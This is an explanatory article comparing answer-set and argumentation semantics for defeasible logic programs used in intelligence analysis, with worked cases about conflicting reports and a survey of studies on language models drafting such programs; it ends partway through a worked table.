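# Logic Programs with Defeasible Rules for Intelligence Analysis: Answer-Set and Argumentation Semantics Compared

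## Reasoning from partial and conflicting reports

Intelligence analysts try to establish what happened, or what somebody intends, from pieces of information such as an intercepted call, a travel record or an informant's tip. Some pieces are always missing, and those that do arrive often contradict each other. A logic program is a collection of basic statements and if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. Since the 1980s, logicians and computer scientists have developed several ways for such programs to handle gaps and contradictions. Most of these methods use defeasible rules. A defeasible rule gives a reason for its conclusion, but contrary evidence can defeat that reason. An example is "If an airline's records list the courier on a flight to Vienna, the courier went to Vienna." This rule is usually reliable, but it occasionally leads to a false conclusion because somebody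 else travelled on the courier's passport.

When defeasible rules conflict, different methods lead to different conclusions from the same reports. An analyst who knows only one method cannot tell how much of the answer came from the evidence and how much from the logic.

### What goes in and what comes out

The analyst supplies reports, background rules (for example, about passports or who can be where) and a question, such as whether a certain buyer was in Vienna on Monday. The program marks the statement as accepted, rejected or undecided. *Supporting Reasoning with Different Types of Evidence in Intelligence Analysis* (Toniolo, Norman and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool of this kind, CISpaces, using a scenario written with the help of professional analysts. People and livestock fall ill in the invented city of Kish, and contaminated drinking water is a possible cause. A team must find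 out whether the contamination was accidental or connected to other suspicious events, such as an explosion at a hotel. Analysts put reports and their own claims into boxes on the screen and draw links to show which support or oppose others. The software turns the links into defeasible rules and marks each box as supported, unsupported or undecided.

In one fragment of the Kish analysis, three reports feed two rules whose conclusions contradict each other. CISpaces offers the analyst three ways of marking the boxes. Two of them each mark a different hypothesis as accepted and its rival as rejected. The third marks both hypotheses as undecided and the three reports as supported. A credulous reasoner accepts as many conclusions as consistency allows, while a sceptical one withholds assent from contested conclusions. The credulous markings show every story the reports permit, which helps analysts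 think of possibilities, and the sceptical marking shows what remains when they set the disputes aside. The 2015 version of CISpaces had neither exceptionless rules nor a ranking of sources, so the analyst had to draw a link between two boxes by hand to record that a person who spends all day in Cairo cannot be in Vienna.

### Why classical logic does not serve

In classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose one report puts the courier in Vienna (v) and another denies it (¬v). From v it follows that v or w is true, where w is any statement, such as that somebody will attack the embassy on Friday. But ¬v rules out v, so w must be true. The same steps also prove that nobody will attack the embassy on Friday. For this reason, classical logic is not an option for reasoning from inconsistent information from several sources, according to the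 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001).

In 1970, Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed a way to reason from conflicting reports that keeps classical logic but divides up the premises. It takes the largest consistent subsets of the reports and draws conclusions from them. Suppose one source reports that the courier flew to Vienna and carried a sample case, another that he did not fly to Vienna and carried a sample case, and a third that the buyer has rented a warehouse. The two largest consistent subsets each contain the warehouse report and one of the courier reports. A cautious version of the method accepts only what follows from reports found in every subset, so it concludes that the buyer has rented a warehouse. A bolder version accepts whatever follows from every subset, even if from different reports, so it also concludes that the courier carried a sample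 case. If a fourth source denies that the buyer has rented a warehouse, neither version still concludes that he has.

This is an improvement, but it works better for reports than for background rules. If an analyst writes "everyone on a passenger list flies" as a classical sentence, a single listed passenger who stays at home creates a contradiction. The consistent subsets then drop either the rule for all passengers or one of the observations. The analyst wants to keep the rule and make an exception for one passenger.

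Classical logic is also monotonic: whatever follows from a set of premises Σ still follows when premises are added. Intelligence analysts, however, must be able to withdraw conclusions. On Monday the passenger list supports the conclusion that the courier is in Vienna, and on Tuesday the airline reports that he never boarded. Nute (1988), in *Defeasible reasoning*, insisted that drawing such a conclusion is not a mistake in reasoning. The conclusion rests on the assumption that the case is normal, which turns out to be false. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, makes a similar point about perception, which is fallible but still justifies beliefs about, for example, the colour of a wall. An analyst may even have to withdraw a conclusion without new information, after rereading the file and noticing a conflict that everyone had missed.

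A logic that gives up monotony altogether would be of little use, because any new item could overturn any conclusion. The usual replacement is a weaker requirement called cautious monotony: if a method accepts both φ and ψ, it must still accept ψ after φ is added to the premises. This matters to a team that files its conclusions and later reasons from the file.

### Facts, rules and two kinds of "not"

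Programs that meet these needs can be built from facts, strict rules and defeasible rules, as in García and Simari's *Defeasible Logic Programming*, the standard account of the system of that name (DeLP). The table uses the arrows → and ⇒ from García, Prakken and Simari's *A Comparative Study of Some Central Notions of ASPIC+ and DeLP* (2019).

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | A basic statement or its explicit denial | The buyer was in Vienna; the buyer was not in Vienna |
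| Fact | A literal that the program takes as certain | The file contains an intercept dated Monday |
| Strict rule (→) | A rule without exceptions: if its conditions hold, its conclusion must hold | Buyer in Cairo all day → buyer not in Vienna that day |
| Defeasible rule (⇒) | A rule that gives a reason for its conclusion, which contrary evidence can defeat | Courier on the passenger list ⇒ courier in Vienna |
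| Strong negation (¬p) | The explicit claim that p is false | ¬boarded: the courier did not board |
| Default negation (not p) | Holds when p cannot be derived | not boarded: nothing on file shows that the courier boarded |

Facts cannot be attacked, so very little of what a source claims can be encoded as a fact. If an informant reports a meeting, the program records as a fact that the report was filed, but it concludes that the meeting took place only through a defeasible rule. García and Simari also require that a program's facts and strict rules never contradict each other, since a contradiction would make every literal follow, as in classical logic. A strict rule that is only nearly true can therefore do far more damage than a defeasible one, because a single fact that conflicts with it is enough to cause such a contradiction.

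Rules also work in only one direction. Take the strict rule "if the buyer was not in Cairo, he was in Vienna" and the fact that he was not in Vienna. In classical logic, it follows that he was in Cairo. A logic program yields nothing about Cairo, because the fact does not match the rule's condition. Gelfond and Lifschitz, who introduced answer sets, gave an example of this form and explained that they treat rules as licences to infer, not as conditional statements that imply their contrapositives. García and Simari do the same. Anyone who wants the contrapositive inferences can add them as rules, and doing so systematically is called transposition. For example, the rule p, q → r brings with it p, ¬r → ¬q and q, ¬r → ¬p. García and colleagues point out that many known guarantees that a system's conclusions will be consistent hold only if its strict rules are closed under transposition.

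Defeasible rules do not list their exceptions. García and Simari consider this their main advantage over the defaults in Raymond Reiter's default logic, an older formalism in which each rule carries its own consistency check. When knowledge changes, whoever maintains the defaults may have to rewrite these checks, and one change can force others. With defeasible rules, adding a rule is usually enough, which is useful when a file grows every day.

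The two kinds of "not" are easy to confuse in English, where "there was no meeting" may mean that somebody looked and found none, or that nobody has reported one. Early logic programs had only default negation, which treats whatever cannot be derived as false. This suits a flight database. A travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk tells the client there is none, because the agent assumes the database is complete. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption. An intelligence file is almost never complete. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added strong negation because traditional logic programming could not deal directly with incomplete information. *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs* (Lierler 2024) explains that a program with both negations and a single answer set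 can return yes, no or unknown. It returns no only if it has derived the explicit denial, and unknown if it has derived neither the statement nor its denial.

The closed-world assumption then becomes a rule, not p → ¬p, that the programmer writes where it is warranted. It may be warranted for a cooperative airline's passenger list, but applied to clandestine meetings it would treat every collection failure as evidence that no meeting took place.

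DeLP also answers "undecided" when the program contains relevant information but cannot settle the matter, and "unknown" when the program has no bearing on the statement. This distinction is useful because conflicting reports and missing reports call for different next steps.

### Where the methods come from

The methods have three origins. Answer sets come from logic programming. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1988), in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, interpreted programs with default negation through stable models, which they described, in Robert Moore's phrase, as "possible sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold". A program may have one stable model, several or none. Stable models became answer sets when strong negation was added in 1991. Argumentation comes from philosophy, where John Pollock, from 1967 on, developed a theory of provisional reasons and what defeats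 them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Defeasible Reasoning*). Simari and Loui (1989), in *A Mathematical Treatment of Defeasible Reasoning and its Implementation*, set out to unify the existing argument-based approaches. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, ignored the content of arguments and considered only which arguments attack which. On his account, a statement is believable if an argument for it can be defended against every attacking argument. He proved that logic programming and most of the major systems for revisable reasoning are special cases of this idea. DeLP grew out of Simari and Loui's work. ASPIC+, a general framework for arguments built from strict and defeasible rules, grew out of a European research project and drew on Pollock. The third origin is defeasible logic, begun by Donald Nute, which computes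 a single set of conclusions without building arguments.

Dung thought the older approaches and his own were two ways of describing the same reasoning. In the style of Gelfond and Lifschitz, a set of beliefs is stable if applying the rules under those beliefs yields the same set. A set of arguments is stable if it counters the arguments outside it. The two tests agree for many bodies of evidence.

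### Three cases

Three small invented cases show where answer-set and argumentation semantics stop agreeing. In each case, the reports themselves are facts, the inference from a report to its content is defeasible, and no source ranks above another.

In the Vienna case, the question is whether a buyer was in Vienna on Monday. A flight record indicates that a courier was there that day, and an intercepted call indicates that the courier met the buyer in person that day. But a stamp in the buyer's passport indicates that the buyer spent the whole day in Cairo.

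```
flight record    ⇒  v     courier in Vienna on Monday
intercept        ⇒  m     courier met the buyer in person that day
passport stamp   ⇒  c     buyer in Cairo all that day
v, m             →  b     buyer in Vienna
c                →  ¬b
```

(Here v means that the courier was in Vienna for the whole of Monday; otherwise the rule from v and m to b would have exceptions.) No report directly contradicts another, and any two of v, m and c can be true together. If the flight record is misleading, for instance, the courier may have met the buyer in Cairo. But all three together give b and ¬b. García and Simari discuss a slightly simpler program of this form, in which two defeasible conclusions clash only through strict rules, and note that several approaches accept such a conclusion because no rule has its negation as a conclusion. Transposition would add such rules, including m, ¬b → ¬v,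 by which the meeting and the buyer's absence from Vienna count against the flight record. A method's answer depends a good deal on whether it has these rules or some other way of detecting the clash.

The sponsor case concerns the buyer's employer. An invoice points to organisation A and phone records point to organisation B. The buyer works for at most one of them. Each organisation normally buys for military purposes.

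```
invoice          ⇒  A     buyer works for A
phone records    ⇒  B     buyer works for B
A                →  ¬B
B                →  ¬A
A                ⇒  military purpose
B                ⇒  military purpose
```

Transposition changes nothing here because the two strict rules are already transpositions of each other. The question is whether to accept the military purpose, which is a floating conclusion, meaning that contradictory lines of reasoning both lead to it. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers tend to be doves and Republicans hawks, and both doves and hawks tend to be political. It seems natural to conclude that Nixon was political, whether he was a hawk or a dove. The same inference seems less safe in the sponsor case, because at least one of the two documents is misleading, and a forged invoice would hardly be a reason to trust the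 phone records.

In the informant case, an informant reports that a meeting took place. One source indicates that the informant is under hostile control, and another indicates that he is not. Hostile control would be a reason to believe that there was no meeting.

```
informant's report  ⇒  meeting
source 1            ⇒  k     informant under hostile control
source 2            ⇒  ¬k
k                   ⇒  ¬meeting
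```

The last rule treats hostile control as a reason to believe that the meeting did not take place. An analyst might prefer a weaker rule, under which hostile control only removes the report's value as evidence. In the same way, red lighting makes a wall's red appearance worthless as evidence that the wall is red, but does not show that it is some other colour. Pollock's theory allows both kinds of defeater.

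When two equal sources contradict each other about k, a sceptical reasoner leaves k undecided. The remaining question is whether the meeting should then be undecided too. García and Simari give an example with the same structure, again about Nixon. People who live in Chicago presumably own a gun, pacifists who live there presumably do not, and whether Nixon is a pacifist is in dispute. One policy, ambiguity blocking, ignores any conclusion that depends on a disputed claim, so the informant's report of the meeting stands unopposed. The other, ambiguity propagation, extends the doubt about the informant to the meeting. Logicians have defended both policies.

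## Writing reports and rules as a logic program

Writing each of the three cases as a program required decisions, such as which rules to make strict. Different decisions would have given every method a different program to work from. An analyst who gets a strange answer therefore has to ask whether the method or the program caused it. Most mistakes in writing a program show up in its answers.

### What the source reported and what happened

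The informant case keeps the report, which is a fact, apart from its content, which follows only by a defeasible rule:

```
reported(informant, meeting)
r1:  reported(informant, meeting)  ⇒  meeting
```

An author in a hurry may enter the fact `meeting` instead. The program then still concludes that the meeting took place, even after the informant admits that he made it up. If contrary evidence makes no difference, that is a sign of this mistake. A good test for a fact is whether it would still be true if the source were lying.

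*CISpaces.org* (Cerutti, Norman and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates a web-based successor to CISpaces on about 400 Twitter posts from the New York area during Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The researchers replaced the words about flooding with words about a virus outbreak and riots. Some of the original posts reported that the New York Stock Exchange had flooded, and later posts debunked this. If a program had encoded the flooding of the exchange as a fact, the later posts could not have overturned it.

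CISpaces.org avoids the problem by entering each extracted claim as a premise that other arguments can attack. García and colleagues do much the same with a presumption, which is a defeasible rule with no conditions, such as `⇒ meeting`. Both methods are convenient, but the logic does not record who made the claim. CISpaces.org links each claim to the original post, which the analyst can read but the rules do not use. With `reported` facts, one general rule can cover everything the informant has reported, and one later finding against him weakens all of it.

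### Strict or defeasible

An analyst can decide whether a background rule is strict or defeasible by considering how they would react if told that its conditions held but its conclusion failed. If one report placed the buyer in Cairo all day and another put him in Vienna at noon, the analyst would doubt one of the reports, not the principle that a person is in one city at a time, so that rule is strict. If a listed passenger turned out not to have flown, the analyst would make an exception for him, so the rule that listed passengers took the flight is defeasible.

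Whether a rule has exceptions can depend on the scope of the file. "A passenger stays with the trip until it ends" may have no exceptions in a database of completed journeys, but it has many in an intelligence file. *Textual Inference by Combining Multiple Logic Programming Paradigms* (Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, 2005) describes an answer-set program for questions about short travel stories. In one story, John packs his laptop in his hand luggage in Paris and takes a plane to Baghdad. The program concludes that the laptop is in Baghdad the next day. In a second story, the plane stops in Rome, where John is arrested before it leaves again, and the program withdraws the conclusion that he reaches Baghdad. It can do this because the rule that passengers stay with their trip is a default. If the rule were strict, the program would conclude both that John stayed on the trip and that he left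 it, so it would have no consistent answer.

The opposite mistake is to write a strict rule as a defeasible one. Suppose the Vienna case contained `v, m ⇒ b` and `c ⇒ ¬b`. The arguments for b and ¬b would attack each other, but nothing would attack v, m or c. Most argument-based methods would leave the buyer's presence in Vienna undecided and still accept that the courier was in Vienna all day, that he met the buyer in person that day and that the buyer spent the whole day in Cairo. These three conclusions cannot all be true, which is a sign that a strict rule has been written as defeasible. The Netherlands Police use a system that, like CISpaces, has no strict rules.

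### When nothing is on file

Apart from a closed-world rule for complete records and no rule at all for secret meetings, there is a third option, which is to assume that a statement is true until the file denies it:

```
not ¬passport(X)     →  passport(X)        travellers normally have passports
```

The travel program by Baral and colleagues has such rules for passports and luggage. Each of the three treatments is right for some subjects, and one program can combine them. To check the choice for a subject, the analyst can remove every report on it and run the query again. If the program then answers "no" about a meeting that nobody has tried to detect, it has a closed-world rule that it should not have. If it answers "unknown" for a person missing from a complete passenger list, it lacks a closed-world rule that it needs.

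A program often needs more rules to answer "no" than its author expects. Baral and colleagues wanted their program to answer that John's laptop was not in Baghdad after the arrest in Rome. To get "no" instead of "unknown", they had to add a defeasible rule that when police arrest a passenger, his hand luggage also leaves the plane.

Labels on a screen can cause the same confusion. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that counts a statement as rejected when every argument for it fails, which does not show that the statement is false. For example, the informant's report of a meeting may be worthless even though the meeting took place. The tool has a separate label, "absent", for a key conclusion that the program cannot derive either way.

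### Writing an exception

Take the rule that a listed passenger flew, with cancellation as an exception. Here are three ways to write it:

```
A.      listed(X), ¬cancelled(X)     ⇒  flew(X)
B.      listed(X), not cancelled(X)  →  flew(X)
C.  r:  listed(X)                    ⇒  flew(X)
        cancelled(X)                 ⇒  ¬r
```

Version A is a common mistake. It uses strong negation, so it applies only when someone has established that the passenger did not cancel. People rarely report this, so the rule almost never applies, and the analyst sees "unknown" for passengers who obviously flew. Version B is the usual form in an answer-set program. Version C names the rule r and writes the exception as a second rule that denies r. An argument that defeats another in this way is called an undercutter, whereas a rebuttal supports the opposite conclusion.

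Bowers and colleagues use version C to model *Popov v. Hayashi*, a lawsuit over a baseball. One fact in the model is that Popov testified that he had full control of the ball, and a defeasible rule supports the conclusion that he did. Another rule blocks this inference if inconsistent testimony is unreliable and Popov's testimony was inconsistent. The full model has 19 facts, 20 attackable assumptions and 38 rules.

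Writing an undercutter as a rebuttal can destroy good evidence. Suppose that the informant is certainly under hostile control (k), and that a hotel bill also indicates that the meeting took place:

```
r1:  informant's report  ⇒  meeting
r2:  hotel bill          ⇒  meeting
```

The exception `k ⇒ ¬r1` removes only the informant's report, so the hotel bill still supports the meeting. The rule `k ⇒ ¬meeting` makes hostile control count against the hotel bill too, and if the reasons are equally ranked, the meeting becomes undecided. When discrediting one source weakens an independent one, a rebuttal like this second rule may be the cause. In the system that Bowers and colleagues use, a rebuttal fails against a higher-ranked argument, but an undercutter such as `k ⇒ ¬r1` always succeeds.

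DeLP programs often express an exception as a second rule with an added condition. In an example from García and Simari, a good price is a reason to buy a stock, and a good price together with a risky company is a reason not to. DeLP's usual criterion favors the second rule because it includes the first rule's condition and adds another. If "good price" is left out of the second rule, neither rule is more specific than the other, and the answer for a stock with a good price in a risky company becomes "undecided".

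### Reversed forms of strict rules

*On the links between argumentation-based reasoning and nonmonotonic reasoning* (2017) states that an ASPIC+ system must include the reversed forms that transposition adds. They are needed because an ASPIC+ argument can rebut only a conclusion that comes from a defeasible rule. In the Vienna case, b and ¬b both come from strict rules. Without the reversed forms, no argument in the program attacks any other, and the system accepts both that the buyer was in Vienna and that he was not. DeLP detects the contradiction without the reversed forms because it checks for contradictions that arise through strict rules. In answer-set programs, the reversed forms have different effects.

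Reversing a rule is also a good test of whether it is strict, because a gap can be easier to see in the reversed form. One reversed form of "The courier was in Vienna on Monday and met the buyer in person that day, so the buyer was in Vienna that day" is "The courier met the buyer in person on Monday and the buyer was not in Vienna that day, so the courier was not in Vienna on Monday." This is doubtful, because the courier could have met the buyer in Bratislava in the morning and reached Vienna by the evening. The original rule has the same gap, which is why v in the Vienna case stands for the whole of Monday.

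### Extraction before language models

Translating reports and rules into a logic program by hand is slow. Baral and colleagues translated their stories themselves and left automatic translation to future work. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) gives anecdotal figures of four or five pages of legislation a day for an experienced coder. Earlier programs for extracting legal rules used hand-written grammar patterns and worked reasonably well, but they needed many rounds of adjustment, depended on the format of the text and saved little time overall.

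CISpaces.org (2018) extracted simple claims as triples of noun, relation and noun. It built templates from text that matched part-of-speech patterns around proper nouns, then applied them to new posts. It grouped the claims by frequency and showed them to the analyst, who decided which to include and drew the inferences by hand. A frequent claim may still have only one source, because hundreds of accounts can copy the same post. An earlier program sorted posts about the London riots into claims and counterclaims with a reported precision of 0.86. Cerutti and colleagues think this figure is probably too high, because about 60% of the posts were retweets.

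### Drafting rules with a language model

Language models can now draft the rules as well as the facts. Usually, the model picks out the statements in a text and writes them as facts and rules, a parser and a person check the draft, and a solver computes the conclusions.

ABDA-NL, whose model of the baseball case appears above, follows this procedure closely. A user describes a new fact or rule in plain English. A language model receives this request and the current program, and must return a structured proposal with conditions, a conclusion, a rule type and a plain-language description of every new term. Ordinary code rejects proposals that are malformed or refer to nonexistent rules, and the model gets up to three attempts. A second model call checks for subtler problems, such as a mismatch between the request and the rule, but its comments are only advisory. The user then sees the proposal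 both in symbols and as a sentence, and decides whether to apply it.

The sentence comes from a fixed template that uses "necessarily" for a strict rule and "normally" for a defeasible one, so the user has a good chance of noticing when the language model has written one kind of rule as the other. A conventional argumentation program, rather than the language model, works out what follows from the rules and computes every label.

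This division of labour makes sense because, if the rules are right, a conventional solver avoids the errors that language models make. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 language models handle ASPIC+ programs without a solver. Its 1,440 problems cover twelve tasks, such as finding the status of a claim or explaining why an argument fails. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the problems completely, and the next best solved 62.9%. Models often got most of an answer right and one part wrong. On the task of finding the status of several claims, Qwen3.5-27B earned 88.7 points out of 100 for partial correctness but solved only 35.8% of the problems completely. Errors on that task were more frequent with long chains of rules and with claims whose correct status was undecided, both of which are common in intelligence work. The tests did not include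 Anthropic's models or OpenAI's proprietary ones.

### How well the models translate

*LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) compares language models working alone with the same models writing answer-set programs. In the second condition, the model receives the problem and a short guide to the programming language, then writes a program. Clingo, a widely used answer-set solver, runs the program and returns the output to the model, which either revises the program or accepts the result. The instructions are the same for every kind of problem.

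Three of the tests involve defaults and exceptions. Two come from the MultiLogicNMR benchmark, where the text contains defaults that can lead to several coherent sets of conclusions. In the sceptical test, the task is to decide whether a conclusion holds in all of these sets, and in the credulous test, whether it holds in at least one. The third test, BoardgameQA, contains contradictory information with stated priorities. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the model alone and then for the model with clingo.

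| Model | Sceptical | Credulous | BoardgameQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5 → 100.0 | 61.0 → 93.8 | 89.8 → 96.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.3 → 98.3 | 36.2 → 98.3 | 93.0 → 94.7 |
| o4-mini | 67.5 → 95.8 | 69.7 → 84.0 | 88.2 → 85.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39.3 → 83.8 | 46.8 → 73.5 | 81.0 → 91.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57.7 → 74.3 | 51.0 → 55.3 | 71.3 → 44.0 |

The solver helps most where a question allows several coherent sets of conclusions, because it can list them all, while a model working alone tends to miss some. On BoardgameQA, the average fell slightly with the solver, from 84.7% to 82.4%, mostly because DeepSeek V3 did badly with it. Ishay and Lee suggest that models do well alone on this test because the text states the priorities, which makes resolving conflicts routine. Intelligence reports seldom state priorities.

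Accuracy fell sharply when Ishay and Lee repeated the experiment with a solver for monotonic logic, leaving out the guide in both conditions. The models scored 35.8% on the sceptical test and 35.0% on the credulous one, compared with 92.9% and 84.3% with answer sets. Guessing would give about 33%. Most of the answers with the monotonic solver were "unknown", because such a solver cannot directly express default negation.

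Other experiments with a solver in the loop produced even higher scores. Szeider (2026), in *ASP-Bench*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 128 problems in plain English, including puzzles, schedules and a murder mystery. The model wrote and repaired answer-set programs, choosing when to stop, and solved every problem in every run. Szeider notes that in an earlier study, ChatGPT-3.5, with a single attempt per problem, wrote flawed programs for 17 of 21 graph problems.

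Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026), in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, gave language models an hour to write a program from scratch that answers questions about images. The models received the contents of the images as facts. On a set of real photographs, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 92.8% and 98.8%, while a program written by hand scored 77.5%. GPT-5 scored 41.8%, mostly because its programs derived no answer for many questions.

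These results show that the stronger models can write correct programs when the problem is precise. A puzzle includes all the relevant information, and Higuera Ruiz and colleagues gave each model 100 training examples to test its program on. An analyst has no such examples. Long programs are also a problem because somebody has to check the rules. For the photographs, Opus wrote 343 rules, while the handwritten program had 57.

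### Mistakes that a solver does not catch

A solver can detect that a program does not run or has no answer set, but not that a rule misrepresents the text. In Ishay and Lee's tests on logic puzzles, revision reduced the number of final programs with syntax errors from 360 to 18 for models that reason at length before answering. The number of programs that ran but gave a wrong answer rose slightly, from 117 to 127. Of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted as correct, 5% were wrong, compared with 37% for DeepSeek V3.

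Horner and colleagues tested the quality of the rules directly by having language models translate clauses on complaint handling from an Australian telecommunications code into defeasible logic, then comparing the output with an expert version of 52 rules. GPT-4o with extra training on 44 other clauses had the best balance of precision and recall. It wrote 45 rules, of which 36 matched an expert rule in both conditions and conclusion, for a precision of 80% and a recall of 69%. Without extra training, 32 of its 47 rules matched. An earlier grammar-based program had a precision of 59% and a recall of 67%, but its designers counted the expert rules differently, so the comparison is rough. The study did not test whether the models could answer legal questions without a formal translation.

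The errors correspond closely to the modelling mistakes described above. One clause says that a company may close a complaint only if the customer consents or if the company has complied with certain other clauses. A model wrote these exceptions but left out the general rule that the company must not close a complaint. Another draft included the general rule but made it depend on explicit denials of all four exceptions, which is the mistake in version A of the passenger rule. Some rules had conditions that are not in the clause. The study could not show how often models confuse strict and defeasible rules, because its output format had only defeasible ones. The study also left out priorities between rules, which were rare in these clauses.

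Inconsistent naming may be the most harmful error for an analyst. The expert version always used `resolvable15Days`, but the models wrote `resolveIn15Days`, `resolvedBy15Days` and `cannotResolveIn15Days` in different clauses. If one report produces `buyer_in_vienna` and another produces `¬buyer_visited_vienna`, the program contains no conflict and accepts both without warning. When Horner and colleagues gave the models a list of all earlier terms, the models reused more of them, but often in the wrong places. The researchers suggest listing only the most relevant terms, or adding a step that merges similar ones.

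A reviewer can use the signs from the first half of this section to test a draft. If suspending a report changes none of the conclusions that depend on it, and no other report supports them, the claim was probably entered as a fact. If two reports contradict each other in English but produce no conflict in the program, the program probably uses different names for the same thing. ABDA-NL makes the first test easy because a user can switch off any assumption or defeasible rule and see which conclusions would change before confirming.

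Human coders also disagree about how to translate a text. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible rules. The coders agreed on only about 3% of the rules, even when rules with the same meaning counted as a match. After they settled on a common list of terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%, so it helps to fix the vocabulary before a person or a model writes any rules. Even then, two careful analysts may write different programs from the same reports, so it is worth comparing their programs before comparing methods.

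## Drawing conclusions with answer sets

A solver works out what follows from the reports and rules in a program. Answer-set semantics treats the program as a description of what a reasonable person could believe. In their 2004 lecture slides, *Reasoning in Answer Set Prolog*, Baral and Gelfond give this person two instructions: satisfy every rule, and "Believe nothing you are not forced to believe". An answer set is a consistent set of literals that meets both conditions.

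### How to test a set of beliefs

Answer-set code puts a rule's conclusion first, so `p :- q, not r.` means "p if q holds and r cannot be derived". A minus sign stands for strong negation. A rule about every passenger X is shorthand for one copy of the rule per passenger.

A set of literals is closed under a program without `not` if it contains the conclusion of every rule whose conditions it contains. The program's answer set is the smallest closed set, provided that this set does not contain both a literal and its denial. A solver finds it by starting with the facts and applying the rules until nothing new appears. The answer set can omit conclusions that follow in classical logic. Suppose the courier phones his office if he boarded, and also if he did not board. In classical logic, he must have phoned. The answer set contains no phone call, because the file contains neither `boarded` nor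 `-boarded`.

Default negation creates a circle: whether `not r` holds depends on what the program derives, which may depend on `not r`. Gelfond and Lifschitz broke the circle by guessing first and checking afterwards:

1. Guess a set X of literals that does not contain both a literal and its denial.
2. Delete every rule that has a condition `not l` where l is in X.
3. Delete the `not` conditions from the remaining rules. What is left is the reduct of the program.
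4. Derive everything that follows from the reduct. If the result is exactly X, then X is an answer set.

Take the rule that a listed passenger flew unless the file shows a cancellation:

```
listed(courier).
flew(courier) :- listed(courier), not cancelled(courier).
```

The guess {listed, flew} passes. It does not contain `cancelled`, so step 2 deletes nothing, step 3 shortens the rule to "flew if listed", and both literals follow. The guess {listed, cancelled} fails because step 2 deletes the rule and nothing left in the program yields `cancelled`. The guess {listed} also fails, because the rule remains and yields `flew`. The program therefore has one answer set, {listed, flew}. If the airline reports a cancellation and the analyst adds it as a fact, the only answer set becomes {listed, cancelled}.

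Two tiny programs from Baral and Gelfond's slides show how a program can have no answer set or several:

```
p :- not p.                       no answer set
p :- not q.     q :- not p.       two answer sets, {p} and {q}
```

In the first program, a guess without p fails because the rule then yields p, and a guess with p fails because step 2 deletes the only rule that could yield it. The second program describes two rival hypotheses, each of which holds if the other does not.

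### Cautious and brave conclusions

When a program has several answer sets, a cautious conclusion is a literal that belongs to all of them, and a brave conclusion is a literal that belongs to at least one. A brave conclusion is enough to show that a suspect could have reached the scene in time, since this takes only one consistent story, but a cautious conclusion is needed to establish from the evidence that he was there.

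Baral and colleagues use the cautious reading for their travel program. The answer is yes if a literal is in every answer set, no if its explicit denial is in every answer set, and unknown otherwise. A cautious conclusion also requires at least one answer set. If a program has no answer sets, every literal is trivially in all of them. Without this requirement, the answer to every query would then be yes, much as everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic.

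### Encoding a defeasible rule

The standard translation of a defeasible rule adds one condition. "Conditions ⇒ p" becomes:

```
p :- conditions, not -p.
```

In words, p holds if its conditions hold and -p is not derivable. Any rule that derives -p will block this one. When two sources flatly contradict each other about whether the informant is under hostile control (k), the encoding gives each side its own answer set:

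```
 k :- source1, not -k.
-k :- source2, not k.
```

An undercutter needs a name for the rule that it blocks. Baral and Gelfond write `ab(r1)` for "rule r1 is not applicable here", with "ab" short for "abnormal":

```
meeting :- reported(informant, meeting), not ab(r1), not -meeting.
```

The analyst can connect the exception to the rule in two ways. With `ab(r1) :- k.` the analyst trusts the informant until something shows that he is under hostile control, while with `ab(r1) :- not -k.` the analyst distrusts him until something shows that he is not. Baral and Gelfond recommend the second form when a possible exception should be enough to suspend the rule. Requiring an explicit denial, as this form does, was a mistake in the passenger rule because nobody reports that a passenger has not cancelled, but it makes more sense in a service that vets every informant and records the result.

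The same device handles a record that is complete except for one gap. In Baral and Gelfond's example, a course schedule lists Mike for Pascal and John for C, but only "staff" for Lisp. A closed-world default denies every pairing that the schedule does not show, and the entry "staff" blocks this default for Lisp. The program answers no to whether Mike teaches C, and unknown to whether he teaches Lisp. Likewise, if one name in a hotel register is illegible, the analyst can conclude that the buyer had none of the other rooms, but cannot rule out that one.

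### The Vienna case, worked in full

In the Vienna case, v means that the courier was in Vienna all Monday, m that he met the buyer in person that day, c that the buyer was in Cairo all day, and b that the buyer was in Vienna. The plain encoding is:

```
flight_record.    intercept.    passport_stamp.
 v :- flight_record,  not -v.
 m :- intercept,      not -m.
 c :- passport_stamp, not -c.
 b :- v, m.
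-b :- c.
```

No rule concludes -v, -m or -c, so nothing can block the three defaults. The program derives v, m and c, then b from v and m, and -b from c. Because b and -b contradict each other, the program has no answer set.

One conflict leaves the whole program without an answer set, so it returns no conclusions. If the file also contained an unrelated report that the buyer had rented a warehouse, the program could not return that either. The solver clingo would print only "UNSATISFIABLE", without identifying the reports that conflict.

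The strict rules work only forwards, towards b and -b. Transposition supplies the way back:

```
-v :- m, -b.
-m :- v, -b.
-c :- b.
```

Only the literals -v, -m and -c appear after `not`, so the reduct depends only on which of these a guess contains. That leaves eight cases to check. The table omits the three facts, which belong to every candidate.

| Denials in the guess | Defaults left in the reduct | What follows | Result |
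|---|---|---|---|
| none | v, m, c | b and -b | fails: contradiction |
| -v | m, c | m, c, -b, -v | answer set |
| -m | v, c | v, c, -b, -m | answer set |
| -c | v, m | v, m, b, -c | answer set |
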